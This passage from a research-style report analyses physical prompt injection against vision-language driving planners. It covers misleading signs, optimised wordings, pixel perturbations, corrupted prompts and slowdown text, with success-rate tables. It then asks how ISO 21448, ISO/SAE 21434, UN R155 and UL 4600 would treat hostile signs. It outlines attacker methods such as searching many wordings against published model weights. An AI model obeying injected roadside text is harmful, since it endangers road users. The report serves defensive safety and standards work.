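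Plain signs did not always work. In two of the paper's examples, someone holds up a simple sign telling the car to go, and DriveLM still stops for the people crossing. One of these signs succeeded after the researchers changed only its colours. The two failures are weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 78%. The paper's averages are more informative. When the attacker wanted the car to proceed, the method's wordings succeeded against GPT-4o in 66% of cases when printed in plain black and white, compared with 84% for the full method. In UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, the researchers say they do not fully understand why appearance matters.

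The university describes CHAI as the first academic study of such attacks on embodied AI, but research on misleading text for driving models is older. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 paper on the subject.

### How large the text has to be

The attacker in CHAI knows the model's instructions. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who knows neither the user's request nor how the system responds to it. They placed text on everyday objects in two simulators and attacked ten general-purpose models, all from older generations such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. On navigation tasks in a simulated city, the attack succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o but only 31% of the time against Claude 3.5 Haiku. On a real ground vehicle, success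 rates ranged from 80% to 98% across the six models tested.

These rates probably overstate the danger, because Ling and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a target word appeared anywhere in the model's output. By that measure, a model that reported the word "stop" on a sign and explained why it would keep driving could count as hijacked.

The attack's success also depended heavily on how much of the image the text-bearing object filled. The table gives success rates in the simulated city.

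| Model | 13% of the image | 9% | 5% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 92% | 84% | 8% |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 98% | 68% | 22% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 91% | 24% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72% | 22% | 0% | 0% |

A sign fills 5% of a moving car's camera image only briefly, at close range. If the camera has a 60-degree horizontal view and its image is 1.6 times as wide as it is high, a one-square-metre sign fills 5% only within about 5 metres, a distance the car covers in 0.35 seconds at 50 km/h. A 12-square-metre billboard fills 5% at 17 metres. These distances are only a rough guide, because a sharper camera could make text readable from further away. A car waiting at a crossing is much more exposed, because a person with a sign can stand right in front of it.

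### When the planner should obey the sign

Chang and colleagues argue that attack tests miss half of the problem by treating every response to a sign as a failure. They give three examples of a sign that reads "turn right". The first directs the car around a roadblock, and ignoring it could cause a crash. The second is ordinary signage unrelated to the car's route. The third is a lure that sends the car off a cliff. A filter that looks only at wording must treat all three alike.

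They therefore classify text by what happens if the system acts on it. Text is helpful if the resulting plan meets the safety constraints, and misleading if the plan violates them or departs from what the user wanted. Taken literally, these definitions overlap. If a passenger asks the car to go straight and it follows a genuine detour sign to the right, the new plan is safe but departs from the request, so the sign is both helpful and misleading. A developer would have to add that a legitimate safety sign takes priority over the passenger's request.

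The main experiments tested 250 image-editing cases and 100 household robot cases, none of which involved driving. In the image-editing cases, the helpful text might be a copyright notice and the misleading text a demand for a different edit. In the household cases, a helpful notice might warn that the microwave is out of order. An injection counted as successful if it moved the system's plan closer to the goal in the injected text than to the user's goal.

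The table gives the percentage of cases in which each of the seven models followed the text, with and without the defence that Chang and colleagues propose.

| Model | Misleading, no defence | Helpful, no defence | Misleading, with defence | Helpful, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 65.0 | 0.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5 | 45.3 | 0.7 | 100.0 |
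| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 90.0 |
| InternVL3 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 38.0 |

Without the defence, most models ignored nearly all the text, although separate tests showed that most could read it well. GPT-5 followed no misleading text but also missed more than 96% of the helpful text. In a car, that would mean driving past "road closed" signs. In this table, only Claude responds more to misleading text than to helpful text, although Chang and colleagues conclude that most models do, especially in household tasks.

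These rates are far below CHAI's, partly because this test put plain text in a corner of the image without using a search to optimise it, and partly because the text competed with an explicit request from the user. More forceful wording raised GPT-4o's average for misleading text in image editing from 7.8% to as much as 28.7%.

A much stronger attack used full access to the weights of Qwen2.5-VL to alter every pixel slightly. It succeeded in up to 94% of cases on that model, but in at most 14% on InternVL3 and about 1% on GPT-4o. An attacker could compute similar changes for the openly published Alpamayo planners, but would need access to the camera feed to apply them, because a roadside sign can't alter every pixel.

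### Separating reading from judging

The defence calls the model three times. In the first call, the model lists all text and symbols in the image without acting on them. In the second, it compares this list with the user's request and the safety rules for the setting, and decides whether the text is helpful or misleading. In the third, it makes the plan. If the text is helpful, the model follows the text's safety constraints instead of the user's request; if the text is misleading, the model disregards it.

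Chang and colleagues report that the defence keeps more than 95% of helpful cues in most settings and cuts the success rate of misleading text to about 3%. In the table, four of the seven models exceed 95%. Removing all embedded text stopped every instruction, whether misleading or helpful.

The reading and judging steps are both necessary. When asked only to read more carefully, Gemini followed misleading text in 36.0% of cases, up from 5.5%, and Claude in 29.1%, up from 11.5%. With only the judging step, both models ignored almost all text, including helpful text.

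The defence did poorly against the optimised pixel changes, and between 34% and 56% of misleading attacks still succeeded. If it wrongly classifies text as helpful, that text replaces the user's request altogether. The first call also passes a sign's words to the second as ordinary text, so they can influence the judgement itself. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the time taken by three consecutive calls could be a problem for driving.

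The driving evidence consists of two edited street scenes. In the first, the user asks the car to drive ahead and a billboard reads "turn right". The unprotected model turned right, while the protected one drove on. In the second, a sign marks the road ahead as closed. The unprotected model ignored the sign, and the protected one stopped. A model can therefore make both errors in traffic, obeying a billboard and ignoring a road sign, but two successes are too few to establish the defence's error rate there.

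### Changing the planner's text input directly

Other researchers have changed the text prompt instead of placing words in the street. These tests reveal less about the effect of signs, but they show what unexpected text can do once it reaches a planner. Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, altered the prompt in five ways and tested their own planner and their reconstructions of two others on 5,689 frames of recorded driving. The table gives the average trajectory error in metres, followed by the number of frames for which the planner produced no valid trajectory.

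| Change to the prompt | DriveVLM | OpenEMMA | RoboDriveVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (error only) | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Wrong characters | 1.83; 19 | 1.08; 58 | 0.42; 0 |
| Missing words | 0.80; 7 | 1.06; 51 | 1.35; 0 |
| Added driver command | 0.69; 5 | 1.08; 37 | 0.43; 0 |
| Added conversation | 0.71; 101 | 1.06; 2,919 | 0.44; 0 |
| Malicious text | 0.92; 673 | 1.10; 2,490 | 0.40; 2,916 |

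Malicious text barely changed the average error of RoboDriveVLM, but left it without a valid trajectory in 51% of frames. The average counts only valid trajectories, so on that measure alone the planner seems unharmed. Liao and colleagues therefore multiply the relative error by a penalty:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{error with changed prompt}}{\text{error with clean prompt}}\left(1+\frac{\text{invalid outputs}}{\text{all outputs}}\right).$$

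This is an improvement, but the penalty can at most double the score. A planner that fails to produce a trajectory on nearly every frame could still score better than one whose error triples, even though a moving car without a trajectory may be in greater danger. Adapting the planner on 32 test samples reduced invalid outputs under malicious text from 2,916 to 32.

Ordinary corruption sometimes did more harm than malicious text. Missing words more than tripled RoboDriveVLM's error, and a transmission fault can drop a word without an attacker.

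In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested two 2026 driving models, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. They changed capitalization, scrambled words and added wrong characters in the text input while keeping its meaning. In 50 simulated drives where the planner's output moved the car, the corrupted text disrupted the trajectory in 72% of drives with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5. Each planning step used one random corruption, with no search for the most harmful one.

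A drive counted as disrupted if the car's deviation from the recorded route exceeded that of a clean drive by a set amount over several consecutive steps. Subtracting the clean drive's deviation removes the planner's usual error, but not chance differences between two runs. Attributing all of the 72% to the text would require comparing the corrupted drives with repeated clean drives.

In *ReasonBreak*, both Alpamayo models largely ignored malicious instructions when the text was clean. This may be the same unresponsiveness that Alpamayo 1.5 showed to legitimate requests in the *Language2Drive* tests. A later version that follows passengers' requests better could also become easier to hijack. *ReasonBreak* gave the instructions through the text input, so the test does not show how either model responds to a sign.

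### Text that delays the decision

A sign can also be dangerous if it delays the planner's decision without changing it. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, searched for text that makes models reason for longer and tested it on 3,000 road images. Their four best texts slowed three general-purpose models by factors of 1.15 to 6.96. Random text had almost no effect, so the slowdown comes from the content and not just from extra words to read.

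A printed sign still slowed the models by factors of 2.0 to 4.7. In this test, the camera was stationary in an office, less than 2 metres from the sign.

The models in this study were already far too slow to drive a car. In one example, the response took 8.2 seconds with random text and 47.7 seconds with the attack text. If Alpamayo-R1 took seven times as long as the 99 milliseconds it needed in road tests, a car at 50 km/h would travel almost 10 metres before the new plan was ready, instead of 1.4. A strict limit on the length of the reasoning would cap the delay, but the planner would then have to produce a safe trajectory from unfinished reasoning. In *ReasonBreak*, corrupted text made the reasoning much longer in 25% of samples for Alpamayo 1 and 10% for Alpamayo 1.5, but only after repeated attempts on each sample.

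### From single images to a moving car

Most of the sign tests measure only one decision, but a planner may make ten a second. Suppose a car is waiting at a crossing and a sign makes the planner choose "go" for a tenth of a second. At an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the car moves one centimetre. If the sign has the same effect for three seconds, the car moves 9 metres, which takes it through the crossing.

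An 82% success rate across separate images could mean that the sign fails on about one frame in five during every approach, or that it works on every frame in about four approaches out of five. The second pattern seems more likely because consecutive frames look much alike, but the DriveLM test did not measure this.

The closest evidence comes from CHAI's simulated drone, which had to choose between two rooftops for an emergency landing. It always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but chose the unsafe one in 92% of flights with a sign, even though its height, its viewing angle and the lighting changed. A landing drone approaches its target slowly, and this one had only two choices, so the figure may not apply to a car. The result does show that a sign can keep its effect as the view changes.

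GPT-4o's high rates may not apply to newer models either. Chang and colleagues suggest that models become more responsive to text, both helpful and misleading, as their perception improves. Yet GPT-5, which is newer than GPT-4o, followed almost no text in their comparison without the defence. Training a model for driving could also change how often it follows text, which Burbano and colleagues left for future work.

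A useful next test would run a current driving model through the same street scene three times in closed-loop simulation, once with a lure, once with a genuine detour sign in the same words, and once with a blank board. A planner that drives the same way in all three runs ignores the lure but also misses the detour. Outsiders could run this test now on the larger Alpamayo models, because the models and NVIDIA's simulator are both public.

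## Which standard covers a hostile instruction, and which assumptions does it break?

A developer whose planner sometimes obeys text in the street has to decide which engineering process to use. As worded, the standards suggest ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, if someone put up the sign to cause a crash, and ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, if they meant no harm. The planner receives the same image in both cases, so the same weakness can fall under two processes that measure its risk differently.

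### What ISO 21448 leaves out and what it keeps

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, feature abuse and use intended to cause harm. All three exclusions seem to apply to a hostile sign, although the standard's list of definitions has no entry for "cybersecurity threat".

However, the introduction to the ISO standard also lists causes of hazardous events and the standards that cover them. Four of the entries could describe a hostile sign.

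| Cause of the hazardous event | Standards that ISO lists |
|---|---|
| Functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms | ISO 21448 |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse by the user or other road participants | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 |
| The vehicle's surroundings, including other users and passive infrastructure | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and standards on electrical interference |
| An attack that exploits the vehicle's security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 |

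The hostile sign fits several entries in the introduction's overview because it is part of the surroundings, may be held by another road participant, relies on a limitation in an AI-based algorithm, and is meant as an attack. The overview has no rule for a cause that fits more than one entry. The exclusion in the scope presumably takes precedence over the overview, so on a strict reading ISO 21448 does not cover the sign.

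The entry on misuse by other road participants is harder to interpret. Misuse is a kind of use, but a person holding up a board on the pavement is not using the car. Every example in ISO's definition of misuse involves a driver or passenger.

SOTIF's definition of a triggering condition does not depend on intent, so a sign held up at a junction can qualify whether or not the person holding it means harm. SOTIF's causal model therefore applies to hostile signs, even though they fall outside the standard's scope.

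*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for the machine-learning part of a pedestrian emergency braking system, leaves out security because SOTIF excludes antagonistic attacks. If the developer of a vision-language planner did the same, nobody would analyse hostile signs unless a separate security team did.

### Six signs at the same junction

Suppose a car approaches a junction where traffic is coming out of a one-way street on the left. A sign reads "turn left", and the planner turns into the oncoming traffic. The table gives six possible explanations for the sign.

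| Sign | Why it is there | Where the standards put it |
|---|---|---|
| Official sign | It applies to the next junction, 50 metres ahead | ISO 21448, as an effect of the surroundings |
| Flagger's handwritten board | It directs cars into a temporary lane just past the junction | ISO 21448; an insufficiency of specification if nobody specified handwritten boards |
| Advertisement | It directs customers to a car wash | ISO 21448, as an effect of the surroundings |
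| Old sign left standing | Road workers forgot a detour sign, and the street has since become one-way | ISO 21448, as an effect of the surroundings |
| Prank | Teenagers want to film a confused car | Disputed |
| Hostile sign | Someone wants to cause a collision | ISO/SAE 21434 |

The prank could fall between SOTIF and ISO/SAE 21434, because the team applying each standard could reasonably conclude that the other team is responsible. A SOTIF analyst could include the prank as foreseeable misuse by other road participants, because the teenagers don't intend any harm, or exclude it as feature abuse, because they are deliberately trying to make the car misbehave. The text of ISO/SAE 21434, as reproduced on a course-notes site called Vicky's Page, is also ambiguous. The prank fits its definition of an attack path as a set of deliberate actions, but not its description of the analysis as exploring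 what adversaries "with malicious intent" might do.

The applicable standard can also change when the image does not. If an attacker steals an old detour sign from a depot and puts it up at the same junction, the case moves from ISO 21448 to ISO/SAE 21434, but the planner cannot detect the difference. Chang and colleagues look only at a sign's effect on the plan, so by their test all six belong together.

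Intent still matters for estimating risk. Unlike someone who forgets to remove a detour sign, an attacker chooses the place and the moment, and may come back with a different sign after the developer fixes the first problem. But intent is of little use for specifying what the planner should do at the junction, since a requirement can only refer to things the car can detect.

### How ISO/SAE 21434 rates a threat

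The cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), uses a method called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Its seven steps could apply to the hostile sign as follows:

1. Identify what needs protection and the damage that could result. Here the asset is the planner's driving decision, and the damage is a head-on collision.
2. Describe the threat. Someone shows the camera a false instruction, and the decision loses its integrity.
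3. Rate the impact on road users, from negligible to severe. A head-on collision would probably be severe.
4. Work out the attack path. The attacker finds a wording that works, makes a board and takes it to the junction.
5. Rate the feasibility of the attack, from very low to high.
6. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. Decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

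The second step already requires some interpretation, because the analyst has to name the property that the attack compromises, such as confidentiality, integrity or availability. Nobody has altered data in the car, and the camera has recorded the street correctly, so the analyst has to treat the planner's decision as the asset.

The fifth step, rating the feasibility of an attack, is the least reliable. The standard gives three example approaches, and *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) shows that they can produce completely different ratings for attacks that need physical access to a car's electronics. The simplest approach rates feasibility only by the attacker's route: high for a network, medium for an adjacent network, low for local access and very low for physical access.

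Another approach uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used method of scoring software flaws. It multiplies four factors:

$$E=8.22\cdot V\cdot C\cdot P\cdot U.$$

Here $V$ is the attacker's route, $C$ the attack's complexity, $P$ the privileges it requires and $U$ whether a user has to do something. For a physical attack, $V$ is 0.20 and the other three factors multiply to at most 0.556. The score therefore cannot exceed 0.91, and anything up to 1.05 rates very low, so even the easiest physical attack gets the lowest rating.

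None of the four routes describes a sign well. CVSS reserves "physical" for attackers who touch or manipulate the component, but a person holding up a sign does neither, and doesn't use a network. Under the simplest approach, an analyst who calls the sign physical will rate the attack's feasibility very low, which gives a risk value of 2 out of 5 even when the impact is severe. An analyst who considers "adjacent" the closest match will rate it medium.

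The third approach adds up points for the effort an attack takes. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The table applies the standard's example points to four ways of hijacking a planner with a sign. The level chosen for each factor is illustrative.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Inside knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
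| Plain board, for a planner that obeys it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (high) |
| Optimised sign, planner with published weights | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 (high) |
| Optimised sign, private planner | 17 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 35 (very low) |
| Copy of that last sign, after a photo appears online | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (high) |

The photo moves the rating from one end of the scale to the other, although the car is the same. Breier and Hou describe this effect for hardware attacks, where the first attacker may need months but a later attacker needs only the published procedure and the same equipment. The effect is stronger for signs, since a later attacker needs only a printer. Security certification for smart cards rates the discovery of an attack separately from its later use, which ISO/SAE 21434 does not do.

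### What UN Regulation 155 requires

UN Regulation R155 also makes vehicle cybersecurity a condition of approval in many countries. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a page by the security vendor VicOne, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires the manufacturer to have a certified cybersecurity management system and to carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" of each vehicle type. The assessment must consider every threat listed in an annex and any other relevant risk. The approval authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has skipped a listed threat. No entry on the list mentions road signs or text in the street. The table shows the four closest entries.

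| Listed threat | Listed protection | Why it fits a sign poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Someone impersonates a trusted sender of messages, such as another vehicle or a satellite | Verify that messages are authentic and intact | A painted board carries no digital signature |
| The vehicle accepts information from an untrusted source | The same | The car has to accept directions from strangers, such as flaggers |
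| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | The camera works normally |
| Manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as with a magnet near a gearbox sensor | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | Nobody gains access to anything |

The magnet is the best comparison, because it also manipulates a car from outside its electronics. But the magnet makes a sensor give a false reading, whereas the camera correctly captures a real board.

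UNECE amended the regulation in 2024 to improve its explanations and examples of spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155*, but the examples still concern radio messages. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a May 2026 proposal to exempt ordinary equipment that connects to the vehicle only for power.

Hostile signs aren't on the list, but the manufacturer must still consider them under its duty to consider other relevant risks. Where a listed protection is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer must find another. In practice, an assessor can check listed threats one by one, but the analysis of an unlisted threat depends on someone at the manufacturer thinking of it.

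The regulation also requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles for attacks after sale, keep data for investigating them and report at least once a year. A hostile sign involves no intrusion, so it leaves no trace of one. To detect such an attack, the manufacturer would have to keep camera images and the planner's outputs as well as the usual network traffic records.

### Do triggering conditions occur at a stable rate?

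SOTIF's test distances rest on the assumption that triggering conditions occur at a roughly constant rate, so that past rates predict future ones. A simple calculation shows how one hostile sign can break that assumption.

Suppose that a planner dangerously misreads an ordinary sign once in every 10 million encounters, and that 10,000 cars with this planner pass a junction each day. The expected number of errors is

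$$10{,}000\times 10^{-7}=0.001\ \text{per day},$$

or about one every three years. Now someone puts up a hostile sign that works half the time:

$$10{,}000\times 0.5=5{,}000\ \text{per day}.$$

The error rate has risen by a factor of five million. In a city with a thousand such junctions, the planner would normally make one error a day in total, so a single hostile sign would cause as many errors in a day as the planner would normally make across the whole city in nearly 14 years.

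All these figures are invented, and 5,000 is too high for most real streets. The first collision might block the road, and someone would probably remove the sign. Even if that took only ten minutes, about 69 cars would have passed and 35 of them would have made the error. At the normal rate, 35 errors at this junction would take about 95 years.

Could a developer simply include hostile signs in the average? If a share $h$ of all sign encounters is hostile, the overall error rate is

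$$(1-h)\times10^{-7}+h\times0.5.$$

The rate doubles when $h$ is about one in five million. A test fleet would have to pass about 15 million signs to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one hostile sign at that frequency. The resulting estimate would also describe only past attackers, and a single video of a hijacked car could change the number of attackers within a week.

A forgotten detour sign that misleads the planner half the time would cause just as many errors. A hostile author makes the problem worse by searching for signs that work. In ordinary traffic the error rate is an average over all signs $s$, weighted by the share of encounters $w_s$ that involve each one, whereas an attacker can pick the most effective sign from the set $K$ that they are able to try:

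$$r_{\text{ordinary}}=\sum_s w_s\,p_s,\qquad r_{\text{hostile}}=\max_{s\in K}p_s,$$

where $p_s$ is the probability that sign $s$ misleads the planner.

A planner that resists 99% of hostile wordings can still be unsafe, because an attacker can try many wordings on a copy of the model. If the attacker tries 300 and each has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is $1-0.99^{300}$, or 95%. Similar wordings tend to fail together, so real attempts are not independent and the attacker might need many more. Still, each attempt takes little effort, and nobody else sees it if the planner's weights are public. After the developer retrains the planner to resist the first successful wording, the attacker can start searching again, so a low error rate since the last update is weak evidence that the rate will stay low next month.

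### Can a developer specify the set of signs?

A developer can add every official sign to the specification because each country has a finite catalogue of them, but cannot feasibly list every message a text board could display. A vocabulary of just 1,000 words allows $10^{15}$ five-word boards. Even if only one in a million makes sense, a billion remain.

The developer could instead limit the operational design domain to roads with official signs. But the car would then have to judge itself whether it was still within that limit. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that designers have often left this task to human operators. If the car could reliably recognise an unofficial sign, much of the problem would already be solved. The limit would also exclude many roadworks, where a flagger's handwritten board may be the only correct instruction.

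Specifying the car's response, as with passengers' requests, is more promising. A requirement could state that no text alone may make the car enter a one-way street against the traffic. That would cover all six signs at the junction without listing them. But the car would stop or ask for help when police officers or road workers had good reason to direct it the wrong way up a street. The assumption largely holds for what signs may make the car do, though not for how they are worded.

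### Do misuse and attack have different mechanisms?

In older cars, misuse and attacks usually reached the car by different routes. If a driver switches on a highway function in a city, the remedy might be clearer instructions or a lock that checks the car's location. In an example attack from ISO/SAE 21434, the attacker breaks into the car's mobile-data unit, uses it to take over the gateway between the internal networks, and sends forged braking requests. Encryption and access control help against this attack but do nothing about a confused driver, so it made sense for separate teams to handle misuse and attacks with separate methods.

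A prank and an attack on a vision-language planner can use the same board, camera and network. A change that stops one will therefore usually stop the other, and a test of one also tests the other.

The security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, already recognises some of this overlap. One way it suggests to find threats is to start from foreseeable misuse or abuse and ask how someone could exploit it maliciously. Its examples of weaknesses include misuse and a missing specification. If a developer never specified how to treat handwritten boards, that omission is therefore both an insufficiency of specification under ISO 21448 and a weakness under ISO/SAE 21434.

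### Does an attack need a technical vulnerability?

ISO's overview assigns attacks that exploit "vehicle security vulnerabilities" to the security standard. Most engineers would take that phrase to mean something like a software bug, a weak password or an open port. The hostile sign works without any of these, even if every component functions as built.

The definitions in ISO/SAE 21434 are broader than that. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit as part of an attack path, and a weakness is any "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour". A tendency to obey strangers' signs is clearly such a characteristic. The security standard as written therefore covers the hostile sign, and the assumption comes more from how people apply the standard than from its rules.

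That habit can still leave the sign out of the analysis. A security team typically works from a diagram of components and the connections between them. The diagram does not show the street as a connection, although it is one for this planner. The five attacker profiles that Breier and Hou define for hardware attacks show how security analysts usually think about access. They are an owner, a workshop, a thief with brief access to the car, an analyst with a spare part, and a remote attacker who can run code. An analysis of a vision-language planner also needs to include a bystander with a cardboard sign, a profile their paper had no need to cover.

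### Could SOTIF cover the weakness, whoever triggers it?

One response to the divided scope is to treat the weakness as a single functional insufficiency and let the SOTIF team handle it. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) provides a precedent by applying SOTIF's improvement process to sensor attacks, on the grounds that SOTIF's concept of a performance limitation suits the question of what fails when an attacker compromises a sensor. In this process, engineers identify hazardous scenarios, change the design and repeat.

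This is a good way to organise the engineering because the planner needs one rule about text and one-way streets, which a single team can write and test against all six signs. It also makes someone responsible for handling the prank.

Measuring the risk remains a problem because the hostile sign has no dependable rate to compare with an acceptance criterion. A team that tested the planner on a representative sample of signs would estimate the average case rather than the worst case, which is the one it needs. SOTIF includes monitoring cars in operation, but its process for resolving issues does not account for someone actively working around each fix.

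### Is security engineering the better home?

Security engineers are used to opponents who adapt. ISO/SAE 21434 rates attacks by how easy they are, so it does not require an estimate of how often they happen. When several attack paths lead to the same threat, the standard suggests using the highest feasibility rating among them, which fits an attacker who can choose the most effective sign. It also provides for penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers, and for a response plan after each incident.

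Breier and Hou propose that an analyst give a hardware component no credit for resisting an attack until there is evidence that it does. The same rule would suit signs. An analyst assessing a planner would assume that a simple, widely known wording works, and would rate the attack's feasibility as high until tests showed otherwise. This would prevent a very low rating based only on the attacker's need to stand in the street.

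But only one of the six signs is certain to fall under security engineering. If the security team alone handled text in the street, nobody would analyse the forgotten detour sign or the car-wash advertisement, which are probably more common. The team would also have little reason to assess the consequences of ignoring genuine signs. And a developer cannot compare a risk value of 2 out of 5 with a limit of one injury per 100 million km, so cannot add the two results together.

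### Analysing both together

Neither process is sufficient by itself, so the obvious answer is to use both. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), a paper on certifying computing platforms for automated driving, argues that a platform must satisfy ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 at the same time. It also describes threat analysis as inseparable from functional safety in connected vehicles.

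The existing documents give some support to joint work. ISO/SAE 21434 requires companies to set up communication between security and related disciplines so they can exchange information on threats and hazards. Its examples are information technology security, functional safety and privacy. SOTIF is not among them, perhaps because ISO 21448 came out a year later. UN Regulation 155 requires approval authorities to have staff who know about automotive risk assessment. A footnote gives all three standards as examples, with ISO 21448 in its earlier form.

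Some methods analyze safety and security together. *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (2025) cites SAHARA, a 2015 method that adds security threats to a conventional hazard analysis. ISO 21448's bibliography lists a 2018 paper on integrating safety and security analysis for autonomous vehicles. The 2018 paper builds on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Abbaspour and colleagues recommend for functional safety and SOTIF together.

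STPA suits the six signs because it starts from an unsafe action, here turning the wrong way into a one-way street, and then looks for everything that could lead to it. The analysts can list the misapplied official sign and the hostile board together without first deciding whether the person responsible meant harm. They would then derive one constraint on the planner from the whole list.

A joint analysis still leaves the developer without a common measure of risk. STPA finds causes but does not determine how much risk is acceptable, and neither standard contains a criterion that combines an error rate with an attack's feasibility. One way forward is to limit the damage a successful sign could do before the fleet responds:

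$$\text{errors}=\text{cars per hour}\times\text{success rate}\times\text{hours until the response}.$$

At the junction in the example, about 417 cars pass per hour. If the sign works on half of them, the manufacturer would have to react within 17 seconds to keep the expected number of errors below one. If the manufacturer had ten minutes to react, the sign could work on at most 1.4% of cars. A developer can at least test whether a planner meets the 1.4% limit, provided that the testers search for the most effective sign as hard as an attacker would.

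## What would a UL 4600 safety case for such a planner have to argue?

The hostile sign, which does not fit neatly under either ISO 21448 or ISO/SAE 21434, is within the scope of UL 4600. According to UL (2023), a safety case has to consider misleading sensor data, reasonably foreseeable misuse and abuse, and malicious physical acts by pedestrians and others. Holding up a false detour sign is one such act. A developer can therefore cover all six signs at the junction in one argument, regardless of why each one is there. UL 4600 does exclude most details of information security, apart from a security plan and some points specific to autonomous vehicles.

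### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the car stops at red lights". Evidence might be a test report, and the argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. Engineers usually keep splitting a top-level claim into smaller sub-claims until they can support each one directly. They often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, assumptions and the reasoning that connects them.

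A safety case can easily leave out the reasoning that connects its evidence to its claims. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published safety argument for an AI system that attached evidence to the claim that the system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between. A carmaker would make the same mistake if it attached a report on 3,000 advertisements to the claim "the planner ignores advertisements" without explaining why those 3,000 resemble the ones its cars will pass.

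UL 4600 lists the topics that the case must address. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard's structure. Chapters 5 to 17 consist of numbered clauses with more detailed "prompt elements", which the standard grades as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. For example, developers must consider updating their safety performance indicators (SPIs) when they update the software, while measuring the company's safety culture is highly recommended. A further category lists pitfalls. The lists are not exhaustive, so the developer of a vision-language planner would have to analyse text in the street even if no prompt element mentions it.

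Not every line of the 291-page standard applies to every vehicle. Philip Koopman, a principal contributor, says in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that developers "only have to do the stuff that matters". They must still justify what they leave out. In one of UL's examples, a developer excludes snow from the ODD. Snow may still fall unexpectedly during a trip, so the developer argues that the car can stop in its lane despite the snow, and that this will happen too rarely to add an unacceptable risk. A developer that excludes handwritten boards would likewise have to explain in the safety case what the car does when a flagger holds one up.

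Two kinds of assessment follow, according to Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. Experts from the development team examine the technical content. An independent assessor, who may work for the same company, then mainly checks that the case is complete and that each claim can be traced to its evidence. The developer doesn't have to publish the safety case, and the assessment report gives only the degree of conformity.

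UL 4600 prescribes no technology, sets no acceptable level of risk and has no pass or fail criteria for safety, according to UL's summary. Conforming to it therefore does not mean that a car has passed a safety test, and a developer has to take the acceptable level of risk from another source. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) proposes using the two documents together, because ISO 5083 adds risk criteria and validation metrics to UL 4600's structured argument.

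### Does UL 4600 cover cars with a supervising driver?

UL 4600 only partly covers the Level 2 planners now on sale in China. It assumes that the car drives without human supervision, and it excludes the driver's alertness and ability to take over. A developer therefore can't use it to argue that it is acceptable for the planner to misread a detour sign because the driver will notice, even though reliance on the driver is a central part of any safety argument for a Level 2 planner.

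According to Koopman's answers, UL 4600 applies to the functions of a Level 3 system that do not involve the driver. UL gives the example of a car designed to warn the driver ten seconds before handing over control. The standard covers the failure if the car hands over after six seconds, but not the question of whether ten seconds is long enough for a distracted person.

UL says that parts of the standard may help with less automated vehicles. The truck developer Aurora took this approach for road tests with a human operator on board. *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023) explains that Aurora added its own claims about how it hires, trains and monitors operators. When it moves to driverless operation, it drops these claims and adds others, such as the truck's ability to reach a safe state by itself after a fault. A Level 2 carmaker could also add claims about its drivers,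 but they would be much harder to support because its customers are not professional operators it selected and trained.

### When field data contradict a claim

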